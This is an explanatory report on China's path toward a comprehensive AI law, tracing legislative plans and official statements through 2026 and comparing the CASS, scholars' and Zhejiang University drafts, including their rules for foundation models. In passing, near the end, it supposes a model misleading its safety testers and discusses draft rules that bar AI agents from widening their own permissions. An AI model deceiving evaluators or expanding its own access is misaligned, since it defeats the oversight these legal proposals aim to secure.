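# Proposals for a comprehensive national Artificial Intelligence Law in China

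## How far has China got towards a national AI law?

China regulates artificial intelligence through rules from individual ministries and scattered clauses in laws written mainly for other purposes. It has no comprehensive AI law that covers all sectors nationally. The government has had such a law on its agenda since 2023, and two groups of Chinese legal scholars have published full drafts, but no official draft was public by early December 2026.

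The official record consists mostly of planning documents and short remarks by officials, and much of its information is in small changes of wording. Interpreting it requires some knowledge of who makes law in China and how much inclusion in a legislative plan means.

### Who makes law, and what only the higher levels can do

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, meets in full once a year, in March, and passes only the most fundamental statutes. Its Standing Committee, a smaller permanent body that normally meets every two months, passes most of the others. Statutes from either body are "laws" in the strict sense and rank just below the constitution. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations on its own authority, and these rank below laws. Ministry rules rank below both.

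Many bills begin inside the government. A ministry drafts the text, the Ministry of Justice reviews it and settles disagreements among ministries, and the State Council approves it and sends it to the Standing Committee. The Committee's steering group, the Council of Chairpersons, proposes the agenda for each session. Members usually read a bill three times, and the Committee normally publishes the text for comment along the way, so an AI bill would be visible well before it became law.

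Rank matters because the lower levels lack certain powers. Under the Legislation Law, a ministry may not add to the duties of citizens or companies without a basis in a law or a State Council text. The Administrative Licensing Law is stricter about permits, which are approvals a company must obtain before starting an activity. A law may create a permit. Where no law exists, the State Council may create the permit by regulation or, if necessary, by decision. A ministry may only specify how to administer a permit that a higher-level text has already created.

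Penalties follow a similar pattern. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, ministries can use their rules to establish warnings, public criticism and fines up to a ceiling set by the State Council. Since 2021 that ceiling has been 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or 200,000 yuan for violations that harm life, health or financial security. Ministries need the State Council's approval to set higher fines. State Council regulations can establish any penalty except restrictions on personal liberty, which only a law can establish.

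The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator behind most of the existing AI rules, could not by itself set up the kind of permit system for risky AI products that one of the academic drafts proposes. It also could not threaten large technology companies with fines big enough to hurt them. A State Council regulation could do both, which weakens the common assumption that tougher AI regulation in China has to wait for a statute. But only a statute can deal with crimes, court procedure or the basic rules of civil law, or override existing laws.

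### The ministry rules already in force

China currently regulates AI mainly through three sets of ministry rules. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover the systems that rank and select what people see online. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and those with influence over public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the regulator. The rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover synthetic media such as face swaps and cloned voices, and require labels on content that could mislead the public. The interim measures on generative AI, issued by the Cyberspace Administration and six other regulators, took effect in August 2023. They apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover a company's internal tools or unreleased research models. Providers must use lawfully sourced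 training data, label generated images and video, and act when a service produces illegal content. Services that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms. For penalties, the measures rely largely on higher-level statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. In an interview for Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, credited these rules with resolving new problems promptly. He also wanted the filing, transparency and security-assessment systems moved, in time, from ministry rules to a higher level of law.

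### From "AI law" to "healthy development"

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish a yearly legislative work plan listing the bills and regulations they intend to work on, sorted into tiers. The State Council separates bills it means to submit during the year from bills it is still preparing. The Standing Committee divides its list into bills already under review, bills due for a first reading, and "preparatory" projects, which might not come up.

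An AI law entered this system in June 2023, when the State Council listed a "draft Artificial Intelligence Law" among the bills it was preparing to submit. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a discussion among China specialists hosted at Stanford University, said the government had "quietly announced" the project a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The entry was in the lower of the two tiers, but its title was that of a single statute.

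The Standing Committee was less keen on an AI law from the start. Its five-year plan of September 2023 named 130 bills in its two main classes, and none of them was an AI law. The plan mentioned the "healthy development" of AI only in a general clause about areas where the Committee would schedule legislation as needed. In 2024 the State Council listed its draft AI law again, in the same tier as before. In 2025 it dropped the title and adopted the Standing Committee's phrase, referring to advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI.

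| Plan | What it lists on AI | Where |
|---|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 | Draft Artificial Intelligence Law | Bills in preparation |
| Standing Committee, five-year plan, 2023 | Healthy development of AI | General clause, no bill named |
| State Council, 2024 | Draft Artificial Intelligence Law | Bills in preparation |
| State Council, 2025 | Legislative work for the healthy development of AI | Introductory text, no bill named |
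| Standing Committee, 2025 | Legislative projects on the healthy development of AI | Preparatory projects |
| State Council, 2026 | Comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI | Introductory text, no bill named |
| Standing Committee, 2026 | Legislative projects on the healthy development of AI | Preparatory projects, last item |

In 2025, after two years in which the State Council had listed a bill but submitted nothing, the wording changed from "Artificial Intelligence Law", which can only mean one statute, to "legislation for the healthy development of AI". The new wording no longer committed the State Council to any particular form. It could still mean one statute, but it could equally mean a set of amendments to existing laws, a State Council regulation, or several narrow measures on data and algorithms.

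### What "comprehensive" added in 2026

Both bodies released their 2026 plans on 11 May. Press summaries of the two documents differed in how much attention they gave AI. *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, covered road safety, teachers, childcare and cross-border corruption but did not mention AI. MLex, a regulatory news service, put AI in its headline, *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

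Both readings have some support. In the translation accompanying China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the State Council's new sentence says that "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated". A second clause covers improving legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security and supply chains, and rules for key uses of AI. Since these narrow measures have their own clause, "comprehensive legislation" has to mean something besides them, most naturally a single instrument covering AI as a whole. This is a partial return to the position of 2023, though the word "law" is still missing, and the Chinese term for legislation (*lifa*) can cover State Council regulations as well as statutes.

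But the sentence is in the plan's introduction. The plan lists 14 bills for submission during the year, 28 more in preparation and 24 regulations to write or revise, and none of them is about AI. It names a drafting body for each of the 14 bills and 24 regulations, such as the central bank for the finance law and the Ministry of Public Security for road traffic. It names none for comprehensive AI legislation, so it is unclear from the plan who is responsible for writing it. The AI law had a title and a modest place on the list in 2023, but in 2026 the State Council left it off the list, though it used a stronger verb in the introduction.

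The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills under continued review, three of which had already passed when the plan came out, and 19 due for a first reading. AI appears instead among the preparatory projects. These begin with six new laws and 16 revisions named by title and end with four subject areas without titles: the fiscal and tax system, support for agriculture, online abuse and, last, AI. The "relevant parties" are to press ahead with research and drafting on these projects, and the Committee will arrange a review "as circumstances allow" (*shiqing*).

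The same plan also allows the Committee to take up bills outside the lists where the Party leadership's decisions call for them, including bills to develop "new quality productive forces", the official term for advanced technology industries. The State Council's plan has a similar catch-all heading. An AI bill could be introduced under either provision without first appearing on a numbered list.

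### What a listing commits anyone to

A legislative plan is a work schedule, and missing it carries no legal consequence. For example, the State Council listed an AI law twice in a row, but no bill followed. Officials have also planned a Telecommunications Law for years, and in 2026 it was still in the preparatory tier of both plans.

The tiers still give some indication of how close a law is to passing. The law against cross-border corruption was one of the 19 bills due for a first reading in 2026, and the Standing Committee passed it on 6 November. A bill in that tier has a text, or is close to having one, and can become law within the year, whereas a preparatory project may have neither a text nor a date.

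The absence of an AI law from the lists does not rule one out, because the Committee can pass bills that are not listed and leave listed ones unpassed. At the same November session, it amended 15 laws in a single decision that was not among its 34 numbered bills. That decision was a package of amendments connected with a review of old legislation, which the plan mentions in its text. A new statute on a contested subject would almost certainly take longer, but the wording of the 2026 plan would not prevent the Party leadership from getting an AI law quickly if it wanted one.

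### What officials said in 2026

Officials' remarks became somewhat more forceful over the year, although the speakers also changed. On 9 March the chairman of the Standing Committee, Zhao Leji, delivered its annual report to the full NPC. In *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, Zhao (2026) named the bills that the committee would "formulate" or "revise" in the coming year, then committed only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, used much the same language, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The justice ministry coordinates the government's legislative work and drafts some of the bills itself.

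The minister's other example, the "low-altitude economy" of drones and similar aircraft, suggests that officials can promise "research" on a law they consider premature. NPC delegates proposed a law on it in 2025. The regulators agreed in principle but replied that the industry was still in transition and that there was no mature foreign experience to draw on. They preferred lower-level rules for urgent needs. The NPC committee in charge then recommended that the regulators "strengthen research", advice that Changhao, in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, calls formulaic. Delegates have also repeatedly proposed an AI law, and Changhao found no meaningful update on it in the committees' reports for 2025.

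In late May a deputy justice minister, Wu Zeng, adopted the new term, telling a press conference that the government would speed up "research and advancement" of comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development (Ji, 2026, *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*). The State Council's plan, published earlier that month, had mentioned only "advancement", but the justice ministry, which would have to vet the bill, restored the word "research".

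The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, has been less cautious. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the legislative process for the "AI law", according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. This would revive the title dropped in 2025, but the source is a brief news item that paraphrases Jiang, so the wording may be the reporter's.

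The NDRC gave its fullest statement at a press conference on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said that the government would review China's experience of governing AI and speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Wang described the aim as building the "four beams and eight pillars", or main structure, of a legal system for AI. At the same time, the government would speed up legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses, and set safety standards and ethical guidelines covering the whole life of an AI system. The word "foundational", which was not in the May plans, suggests a framework statute on which more specific rules would rest. In Caixin's account, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Wang gave no date and named no drafting body. Caixin noted that China still had no unified national AI law. In October, it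 had reported another academic proposal, from Zhejiang University.

A Justice Ministry official's remark from the same week deserves less weight because it was a speaker's recommendation with no timetable. Chen (2026), in *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法*, reported on 2 November that Yang Xiangbin, who heads the ministry's bureau for public legal services, had argued at a seminar on international commercial law that China should advance AI-related legislation.

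### The position in early December 2026

The Standing Committee was in session while the NDRC was speaking. Its proposed agenda for 2–6 November, set out in Xinhua's *赵乐际主持召开十四届全国人大常委会第七十四次委员长会议* (2026), included bills on finance, state-owned assets, tax collection and criminal procedure. The only AI item was an international agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that members ratified it on the last day. The vote does nothing to regulate AI companies in China.

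In the most recent official step, the National Data Administration opened draft policy opinions for public comment on 26 November, with 12 measures on the data that AI developers need. Legal Daily's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026) lists among them the use of property rights in data for AI, encouragement to pay for data, and clearer responsibility when data is transferred. Policy opinions rank below even ministry rules and cannot create permits or fines. Still, work on data, one of the subjects the State Council set apart from comprehensive legislation in May, has now produced a public draft.

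The Council of Chairpersons approved the 2026 plan in principle on 24 December 2025, amended it in April and released it in May. If the 2027 plan follows the same schedule, it will get its first approval in late December 2026, but outsiders won't learn until spring 2027 whether AI has moved up from the last line of the preparatory projects.

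## What do the academic drafts propose, and how do they differ?

Chinese legal scholars have published three full drafts of an AI law: the model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the scholars' draft by Zhang Linghan and six colleagues, and a newer draft from Zhejiang University. None is a government bill or has legal force, but scholars usually offer two or three drafts before an important law passes, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times. The influence of such drafts varies. Graham Webster, introducing DigiChina's forum on the model law, recalled that a government office asked a CASS team to work on a personal information law. The team produced a draft in 2005, the project stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

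### Who wrote the drafts

Zhou Hui, deputy director of a CASS office for research on internet and information law, led the team behind the model law. It came out of a CASS project on AI ethics review and regulation, and the team offered it as a reference for legislators in August 2023. Version 1.1 followed on 7 September. Akin's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes this version as an update covering safety and the division of duties and liability.

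A much larger group drafted Version 2.0, dated 16 April 2024. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the drafters came from one company and 20 universities and academies, and included government advisers on AI legislation. After eight months of discussion, they kept the central design, which combines a negative list with filing.

The scholars' draft appeared on 16 March 2024. Six of its seven authors teach at universities, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Global Times reported that all the drafters had experience in legislative work, and that Zhang was one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. The draft's Chinese title marks it as a proposal from scholars, and Legal 500's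 *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' overview, confirms that neither this draft nor the model law has legal effect. The English translation, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, opens with a translators' note that calls the text "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which could be mistaken for a description of an official draft.

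### The model law: a permit before research begins

Version 1.0 of the model law, available in full in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), relies mainly on a negative list, a published list of AI products and services that need a government permit. Under Article 23, the national AI regulator would write the list and update it regularly, based on how important the AI is to the economy and society and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used it. These criteria closely resemble those for grading data in the Data Security Law of 2021, and they suit data better than AI. Article 23 does not mention that an AI system can do serious harm simply by being wrong, without any attack or misuse.

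A company needs the permit before it researches, develops or releases a listed product (Article 24). The applicant must be a legal person established in China and headed by a Chinese citizen (Article 25). A foreign company could therefore apply only through a Chinese subsidiary that meets both conditions. The applicant also needs specialist staff for safety, human supervision and compliance, an ethics review system, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funding.

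Article 26 requires the application to include a safety assessment report and a summary of logs from the technical safeguards. This applies equally to a company that wants to release a finished product and one that only wants to begin research. It is hard to see what a company could assess or log before it is allowed to start research.

The regulator checks the paperwork within 10 working days. After accepting the application, it has 45 days to decide, with a possible 10-day extension, and must explain any refusal in writing (Article 27). Each permit has a fixed duration and scope. If a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk, the holder must apply again (Article 29). For companies that update their software every few weeks, reapplying could be a heavier burden than the original application. The regulator may suspend a permit after a major safety incident,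 or after repeated incidents or penalties, and revoke it if the problems continue (Article 28). Permit holders must display the permit number on their products (Article 30).

Providers of products not on the list must file the product's name, field of use, types of algorithm and a safety self-assessment within 10 working days of launch (Article 44). Article 71 defines AI broadly enough to include most commercial software that makes predictions or recommendations, so the filing requirement would extend far beyond the services that must file now, which are those able to sway public opinion.

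For those services, however, the model law's procedure might be easier than the present system. McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024), in *Regulating AI in China*, write that regulators treat the filing of generative models more like licensing and don't accept a filing until they are satisfied that the model is safe. Under the model law, a product would already be on the market, and the regulator would have 30 working days to issue a number if the papers were complete (Article 45). But the model law does not repeal the existing ministry rules, so companies might have to go through both procedures.

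### The scholars' draft: grading and existing permits

The scholars' draft has no negative list, and its Article 49 requires a licence only where another law or a State Council regulation already requires one. For foreign investors, it adds only that they must follow existing rules on foreign investment. Xu Xiaoben, one of the drafters, told Global Times that foreign companies would face no extra obligations. The model law, by contrast, includes a nationality rule.

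Article 61 instead requires regulators to grade AI by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it could cause. Unlike the model law's test, it does not tie that harm to attack or misuse. Most of the special duties apply to the class called critical AI. Under the draft, only providers in that class must register, although other laws may also require registration. Article 95 excludes scientific research on AI from the law, whereas the model law would require a permit for research on anything on its list. The draft does not define where scientific research ends and product development begins, which matters for companies that do both.

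The scholars' draft places some duties on all AI, not only critical AI. Article 42 requires all developers and providers to assess security risks before offering a product and to keep the records for at least three years. Article 48 requires all providers to embed hidden labels in their content. Cheng told Global Times that the EU's AI Act sorts AI into four levels of risk while the scholars' draft regulates only critical AI, which overstates the difference.

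The two drafts also differ on who should regulate AI. The model law would create a National AI Office with local counterparts (Article 12) and give it powers to write rules, monitor risks and investigate violations (Article 51). Under the scholars' draft, existing ministries would regulate AI in their own fields (Article 59), and a national coordinating mechanism would guide strategy and common standards (Article 58). This is fairly close to the present arrangement, in which the Cyberspace Administration takes the lead and the industry, market, police, health and finance regulators each cover their own areas.

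### Users, workers and copyright

The scholars' draft has a chapter on users' rights (Articles 32–40). Providers must tell users what a product does, where it fails and how to complain. People whose rights an AI product may significantly affect can demand an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI, and have it made again with human involvement (Article 35). If a provider rejects or ignores a request, the person can sue (Article 40).

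The model law is narrower. Article 36 lets users demand an explanation and complain if it is unreasonable, but it gives no right to reject a decision or have a human make it again. The Personal Information Protection Law already lets individuals refuse certain decisions made solely by automated means. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, told DigiChina's forum that, to his knowledge, nobody had enforced the provisions on automated decisions. Putting a similar right into another statute would not solve the lack of enforcement, though the explicit right to sue might help.

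The scholars' draft devotes Article 37 to workers. It would require employers to explain their use of AI when signing a contract, and bar them from punishing or dismissing anyone solely on the basis of AI. The model law has only a general duty to protect workers' rights (Article 14).

Existing law leaves open whether developers may train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment. Article 24 of the scholars' draft would allow this if the use differs from the material's original purpose, does not interfere with its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. The developer would have to mark the source conspicuously, which would be difficult for a model trained on billions of web pages. The model law contains only general commitments to intellectual property.

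China's copyright law has no clause on AI training, as the lawyer Zeng Lin notes in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026). The interim measures on generative AI prohibit companies from infringing copyright, but Zeng says courts can use such ministry rules only to judge whether a company took proper care, not as a direct basis for deciding what infringes. Article 24 would give courts a statutory test, although its vague conditions would leave much open to dispute.

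Article 36 of the scholars' draft makes protection of AI-generated content depend on how much the user contributed. The user owns the rights unless the user and provider agree otherwise. This would largely confirm what the courts already do. According to Legal 500, a Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI image because the user had exercised enough creative control, while courts in Suzhou and Shanghai refused it because the human contribution was too small.

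### Fines, fault and leniency

Both drafts begin with orders to correct the violation, warnings and confiscation of illegal income, and add a fine of up to 1 million yuan for companies that refuse to comply. For serious violations, the model law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Article 61). The scholars' draft allows up to 50 million yuan or 5% (Article 82), the same limits as the Personal Information Protection Law. For a company with revenue of 10 billion yuan, the percentages come to 400 million and 500 million yuan. This difference is small compared with how far both drafts exceed the 100,000-yuan ceiling that normally applies to fines under ministry rules.

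The model law's penalty provisions have some drafting errors. Article 63 punishes companies that work without a permit, but it cites Article 32, which is about answering questions from the public, instead of Article 24, which contains the ban. Its only fine is up to 4% of the previous year's revenue, so a start-up with no revenue could develop a listed product without a permit and owe no fine, though the regulator could order it to stop. The general fines in Article 61 don't cover the duty to test products before launch, in Article 33, but they do cover Article 51, which lists the regulator's own tasks.

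When AI causes harm, the drafts differ mainly on who has to prove fault. Under Article 66 of the model law, a developer or provider that has not met its duties must pay compensation unless it proves it was not at fault. The scholars' draft puts that burden on providers only for critical AI. Providers of other AI are liable if they have failed in their duties (Article 85), and the article does not relieve the injured person of having to prove that failure. The injured person may also claim against the producer or seller of a defective product (Article 88).

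Courts currently start from the ordinary principle of fault liability. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes, and Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026) that a company without fault owes nothing. Neither draft would change that principle. But the Civil Code lets courts presume fault only where a law says so, so shifting the burden of proof is one part of these proposals that needs a statute.

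Both drafts reward companies for good compliance systems. Under the scholars' draft, regulators may reduce or waive penalties if a company has an effective system, cooperates with the investigation, corrects the problem and accepts its punishment (Article 93). The model law is more generous. If a company's compliance programme passes an evaluation, the violation counts as minor and the company avoids administrative punishment (Article 69). Because the article sets no limit on how serious the violation can be, a literal reading would let such a company avoid the 4% fine however much damage it had done. Prosecutors could also decide not to charge companies whose programmes pass.

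### A hospital diagnosis tool under both drafts

In China, software that reads chest scans and suggests a diagnosis already needs approval as a medical device, and neither draft would remove that requirement.

| Stage | Model law, tool on the list | Model law, tool off the list | Scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | AI permit (Art. 24) | No AI permit | No AI permit |
| Before release | Permit and safety testing (Arts. 24, 33) | Safety testing (Art. 33) | Risk assessment (Art. 42) and existing medical approval (Art. 49) |
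| In use | Humans able to take over at any time (Art. 50); new permit if the risk changes (Art. 29) | Filing within 10 working days (Art. 44) | AI advice only a reference for medical decisions (Art. 72) |
| After a missed tumour | Company must prove it was not at fault (Art. 66) | Same | Company must prove it was not at fault only if the tool is critical AI (Art. 85) |

Under the model law, the answers to most of the company's questions depend on a list that has not been written. If the tool is on the list, the company needs a second permit from a different regulator and may have to apply again when it moves the software from city hospitals to rural clinics. Otherwise, the company can build the tool and file the details after launch.

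The scholars' draft is mostly unclear about the period after launch. The grading standards do not exist yet, and regulators would have to identify which products are critical AI. A tool that affects patients' lives seems to fit the definition in Article 50, but the company could not be sure until the regulator told it.

The drafts also differ on who has the right to an explanation. The model law gives it to "users", defined as those who make use of AI, which might mean the hospital rather than the patient being scanned. The scholars' draft gives it to anyone whose interests the product may significantly affect, which clearly includes the patient.

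### Objections to the list and the new office

None of the five specialists who commented on the model law in DigiChina's forum rejected permits outright. Their main worry was that nobody could judge the system without seeing the list. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the organisation behind the English translation, thought the balance between innovation and safety would depend on what was on it. He found the draft "hazy" on how regulators would draw up the list and how it would fit with existing ethics reviews. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold back the technology. Dorwart expected trouble from overlapping filings and security assessments. The writer Johanna Costigan was more favourable, but she overstated the restriction when she called listed products "off-limits", because a company can develop them once it has a permit.

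The forum also reported the drafters' explanation, which presented the list as a way to balance development and safety, with safety as the bottom line. Wang Jun, one of the drafters, argued that consumers' distrust was holding the industry back and that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment". That is a reasonable defence of regulation in general, but it does not answer the objection, because companies would not know their obligations until the list appeared. Article 73 helps a little by requiring the regulator to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect. The legislature would then have to allow enough time after passing the law for the new office to open and write the list.

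The drafters wanted a single office to prevent what Chinese officials call "nine dragons governing the water", where several agencies claim authority over the same area. Shi pointed out that the Personal Information Protection Law had given the Cyberspace Administration a coordinating role, yet supervision of privacy remained fragmented. She thought a new office would need real powers of its own, and that the law would have to limit those of existing agencies. The model law gives the regulator powers of investigation but does not limit the powers of other departments, which are to continue their work "based on their respective responsibilities". Qiheng Chen raised the more basic question of which harms from AI existing laws and regulators could not already handle. Without an answer, it is hard to say where the new office's authority should stop.

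The scholars' draft avoids the cost of a new agency but leaves authority over AI split among many ministries. Its coordinating mechanism has no named head and no stated power to settle disputes between them.

### The Zhejiang University draft

The newest draft, from four law and legislation institutes at Zhejiang University, takes another approach to deciding which AI needs strict control. The institutes released version 1.0 on 24 September 2026, after visiting more than 20 companies and cutting an initial 174 articles to 99. They worked on it alongside research for two Hangzhou bills, one on the AI industry. Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) also mentions exchanges with government departments. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) thought the draft responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch.

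Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, told Red Star News that risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is and what people ask it to do. The draft grades the first two on four levels and the task on three, which makes 48 possible combinations. It presumes that tasks affecting life or health are high-impact, so the chest-scan company would know from the law that its tool's task falls in that category. Sun would let such a tool analyse scans quickly but would not give it the difficult cases, and a system that performed poorly could be used for simpler work. He conceded that the drafters still had to decide how to test reliability and how large a mismatch would break the rules. These are the hardest parts of the scheme, and until they are settled it has the same weakness as the negative list.

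Version 2.0 followed on 7 November and added rules for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Yang (2026) reports in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* that an agent could not widen its own permissions, and that risky actions such as bank transfers would need human confirmation or limits set beforehand by the user. A platform that already lets its own or outside agents place orders could not refuse a competitor's agent without good reason. If several companies contributed to an error, each would pay according to its fault, its control over the process and its part in causing the loss. The user could complain directly to the company that provided the service, without first working out whose model or tool had failed.

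## What would the drafts require of the most capable models?

The model law and the scholars' draft both treat the most capable general models mainly as foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their products. Neither uses the analysts' term "frontier model". The model law gives developers of foundation models six duties of their own. The scholars' draft puts the largest foundation models in its critical AI class and has a separate article on "general AI".

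### Six duties for foundation-model developers

Article 43 of version 1.0, as translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), requires a foundation-model developer to:

1. set up a system to prevent, monitor and handle risks to national security, the public interest, people's rights and economic order;
2. set up systems for managing the model and its data;
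3. write fair rules for using the model, including the duties of companies that build on it, and not abuse a dominant market position;
4. help those companies meet their own legal duties;
5. stop serving companies that seriously break the law;
6. create an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development, and publish a social responsibility report every year.

Much of this closely follows Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law. That article requires the biggest internet platforms to set up a body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise their use of personal data. They must also write fair platform rules, cut off serious offenders and publish regular reports. In the DigiChina forum *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, Qiheng Chen approved of treating foundation-model companies as gatekeepers. But rules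 for gatekeepers mostly govern how a company treats the businesses that depend on it, and only the first and last duties deal directly with what the model itself might do.

The outside body could matter most, because it would supervise development and could therefore look at a model before release. But Article 43 does not specify who chooses the members, what they need to know about AI, which test results they may see or whether they can halt a training run. In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024), Zhou Hui, who led the drafting, later listed weaknesses in how these companies govern themselves, including governance bodies with little authority or representativeness, a shortage of computing power for tests, and companies' preference for their own interests. A majority of outsiders might make the body more representative and counter the company's self-interest, but it would not give the body authority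 over the company or computing power for tests.

The text makes the developer responsible for the yearly report, so the company would be reporting on itself, and Article 43 does not specify what the report must contain. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI instead took the report to be the outside body's responsibility.

The definition of a developer is also a problem, because the Chinese text of Article 71 limits it to those who engage *only* in research and development. Read literally, this excludes a company that both trains a model and sells access to it, as most leading labs do. The drafters probably wanted to separate two roles, not to exempt the largest companies, but a lab facing a fine could argue that it isn't a developer under this wording.

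Version 1.0 also does not define a foundation model or specify whether one belongs on the negative list. Article 43 would apply to a foundation model whether or not it is listed, but only a listed model would need a permit.

Article 4 of the draft makes it a principle for all AI that people can always supervise and control it, but the draft's general fines do not cover that article. Article 50 more concretely requires providers of listed products to ensure that people can step in or take over at any time while the system runs by itself. An unlisted foundation model would be subject only to the principle in Article 4.

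### When a foundation model becomes critical AI

Article 50 of the scholars' draft classes foundation models as critical AI once they reach "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". Compute is the amount of calculation involved, and parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The draft gives no figures, whereas the EU's AI Act presumes that a general model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Chinese wording also leaves open whether a model must meet all three criteria. If it must, a huge model with few users would not count as critical AI.

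For models inside it, Zhang and colleagues propose these duties:

| Requirement | Who must act | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Plan security measures together with the AI itself | Developers and providers | 51 |
| Set up a security unit and name a responsible person, with public contact details | Developers and providers | 52 |
| Register within 7 working days of the regulator's notice | Providers | 53 |
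| Assess security risks at least once a year, fix problems and report to the regulator | Developers and providers | 54 |
| Disclose risks to users and help them supervise the system | Developers and providers | 55 |
| Prepare an emergency plan and report incidents | Developers and providers | 56 |
| Report mergers, divisions and closures | Developers and providers | 57 |
| Assess products regularly, carry out random inspections and tests, and organise drills | Regulators | 62 |

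The inspections and drills go further than the model law's specific requirements for foundation models. A company could do its own yearly assessment, but regulators could test the product themselves or order an outside audit.

The draft's weak point is that the extra duties begin only after regulators designate an AI as critical. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a benefit to innovation. (All five authors' names also appear on the drafters' list for version 3.0 of the model law.) Waiting may be reasonable for an ordinary product, but a frontier model could finish training, spend months in use inside the company and reach the public before the extra duties began. Nothing obliges a developer to warn regulators that a model in training will pass the threshold. The draft also doesn't explain whether a new version keeps its predecessor's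 status or needs a new decision.

Article 56 lets companies interrupt a critical system in an emergency "when necessary" and requires them to resume it promptly once they have removed the risk. It does not give the regulator a specific power to order a shutdown, although the general penalties include suspending a business.

### General AI and the word for safety

Article 77 comes closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. It would require developers of general AI to ensure that it is safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means". Value alignment means getting a system's goals and behavior to match what people want. Developers would also have to make the system more transparent and explainable, regularly assess its safety in light of its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the regulator.

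Article 77 has no size threshold, so it could cover a model too small to be critical AI. But it doesn't specify how often models must be assessed or which tests to run, and it doesn't require a developer to hold back a model that does badly. The regulator could fairly easily penalise a lab that never reported, but it would have much more trouble enforcing the duty to "ensure" safety through alignment, because no known method guarantees safety.

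The Chinese term for general AI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Article 94 defines it as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" usable in several fields, which would already cover today's leading chatbots. The translators therefore chose "general AI", though "AGI" still appears in their version of Article 77. A regulator who preferred the stronger meaning could decide that no such system existed yet and not apply the article. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out the same ambiguity in China's plan for 2026–2030, which calls for exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

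Both drafts also use the ambiguous term *anquan*, which can mean safety, as in a system not causing harm, or security, which includes protection against hackers and threats to the state. DigiChina's translators used "security" where they thought the subject was cybersecurity, data or social stability, "safety" where it was closer to the international field of AI safety, and "safety/security" where both seemed intended. AGORA's copy of the scholars' draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), has "safety and security" in several places where the original English version has only one of the words.

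The yearly "security" assessment in Article 54 and the "safety" assessment in Article 77 use the same word in Chinese, so English readers can see a distinction that the original does not make. A lab might satisfy Article 54 by checking its servers and filters, or it might have to find out whether the model misleads its testers. Which of these applied would depend on standards that regulators had yet to write.

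### Liability for products built on a model

If a start-up builds a financial adviser on another company's foundation model and the adviser unlawfully harms its customers, Article 90 of the scholars' draft makes the start-up liable. The foundation model's provider shares the liability only if it knew or should have known of the illegal activity, failed to act and so caused damage. The liability is then joint and several, so a customer can claim the full amount from either company.

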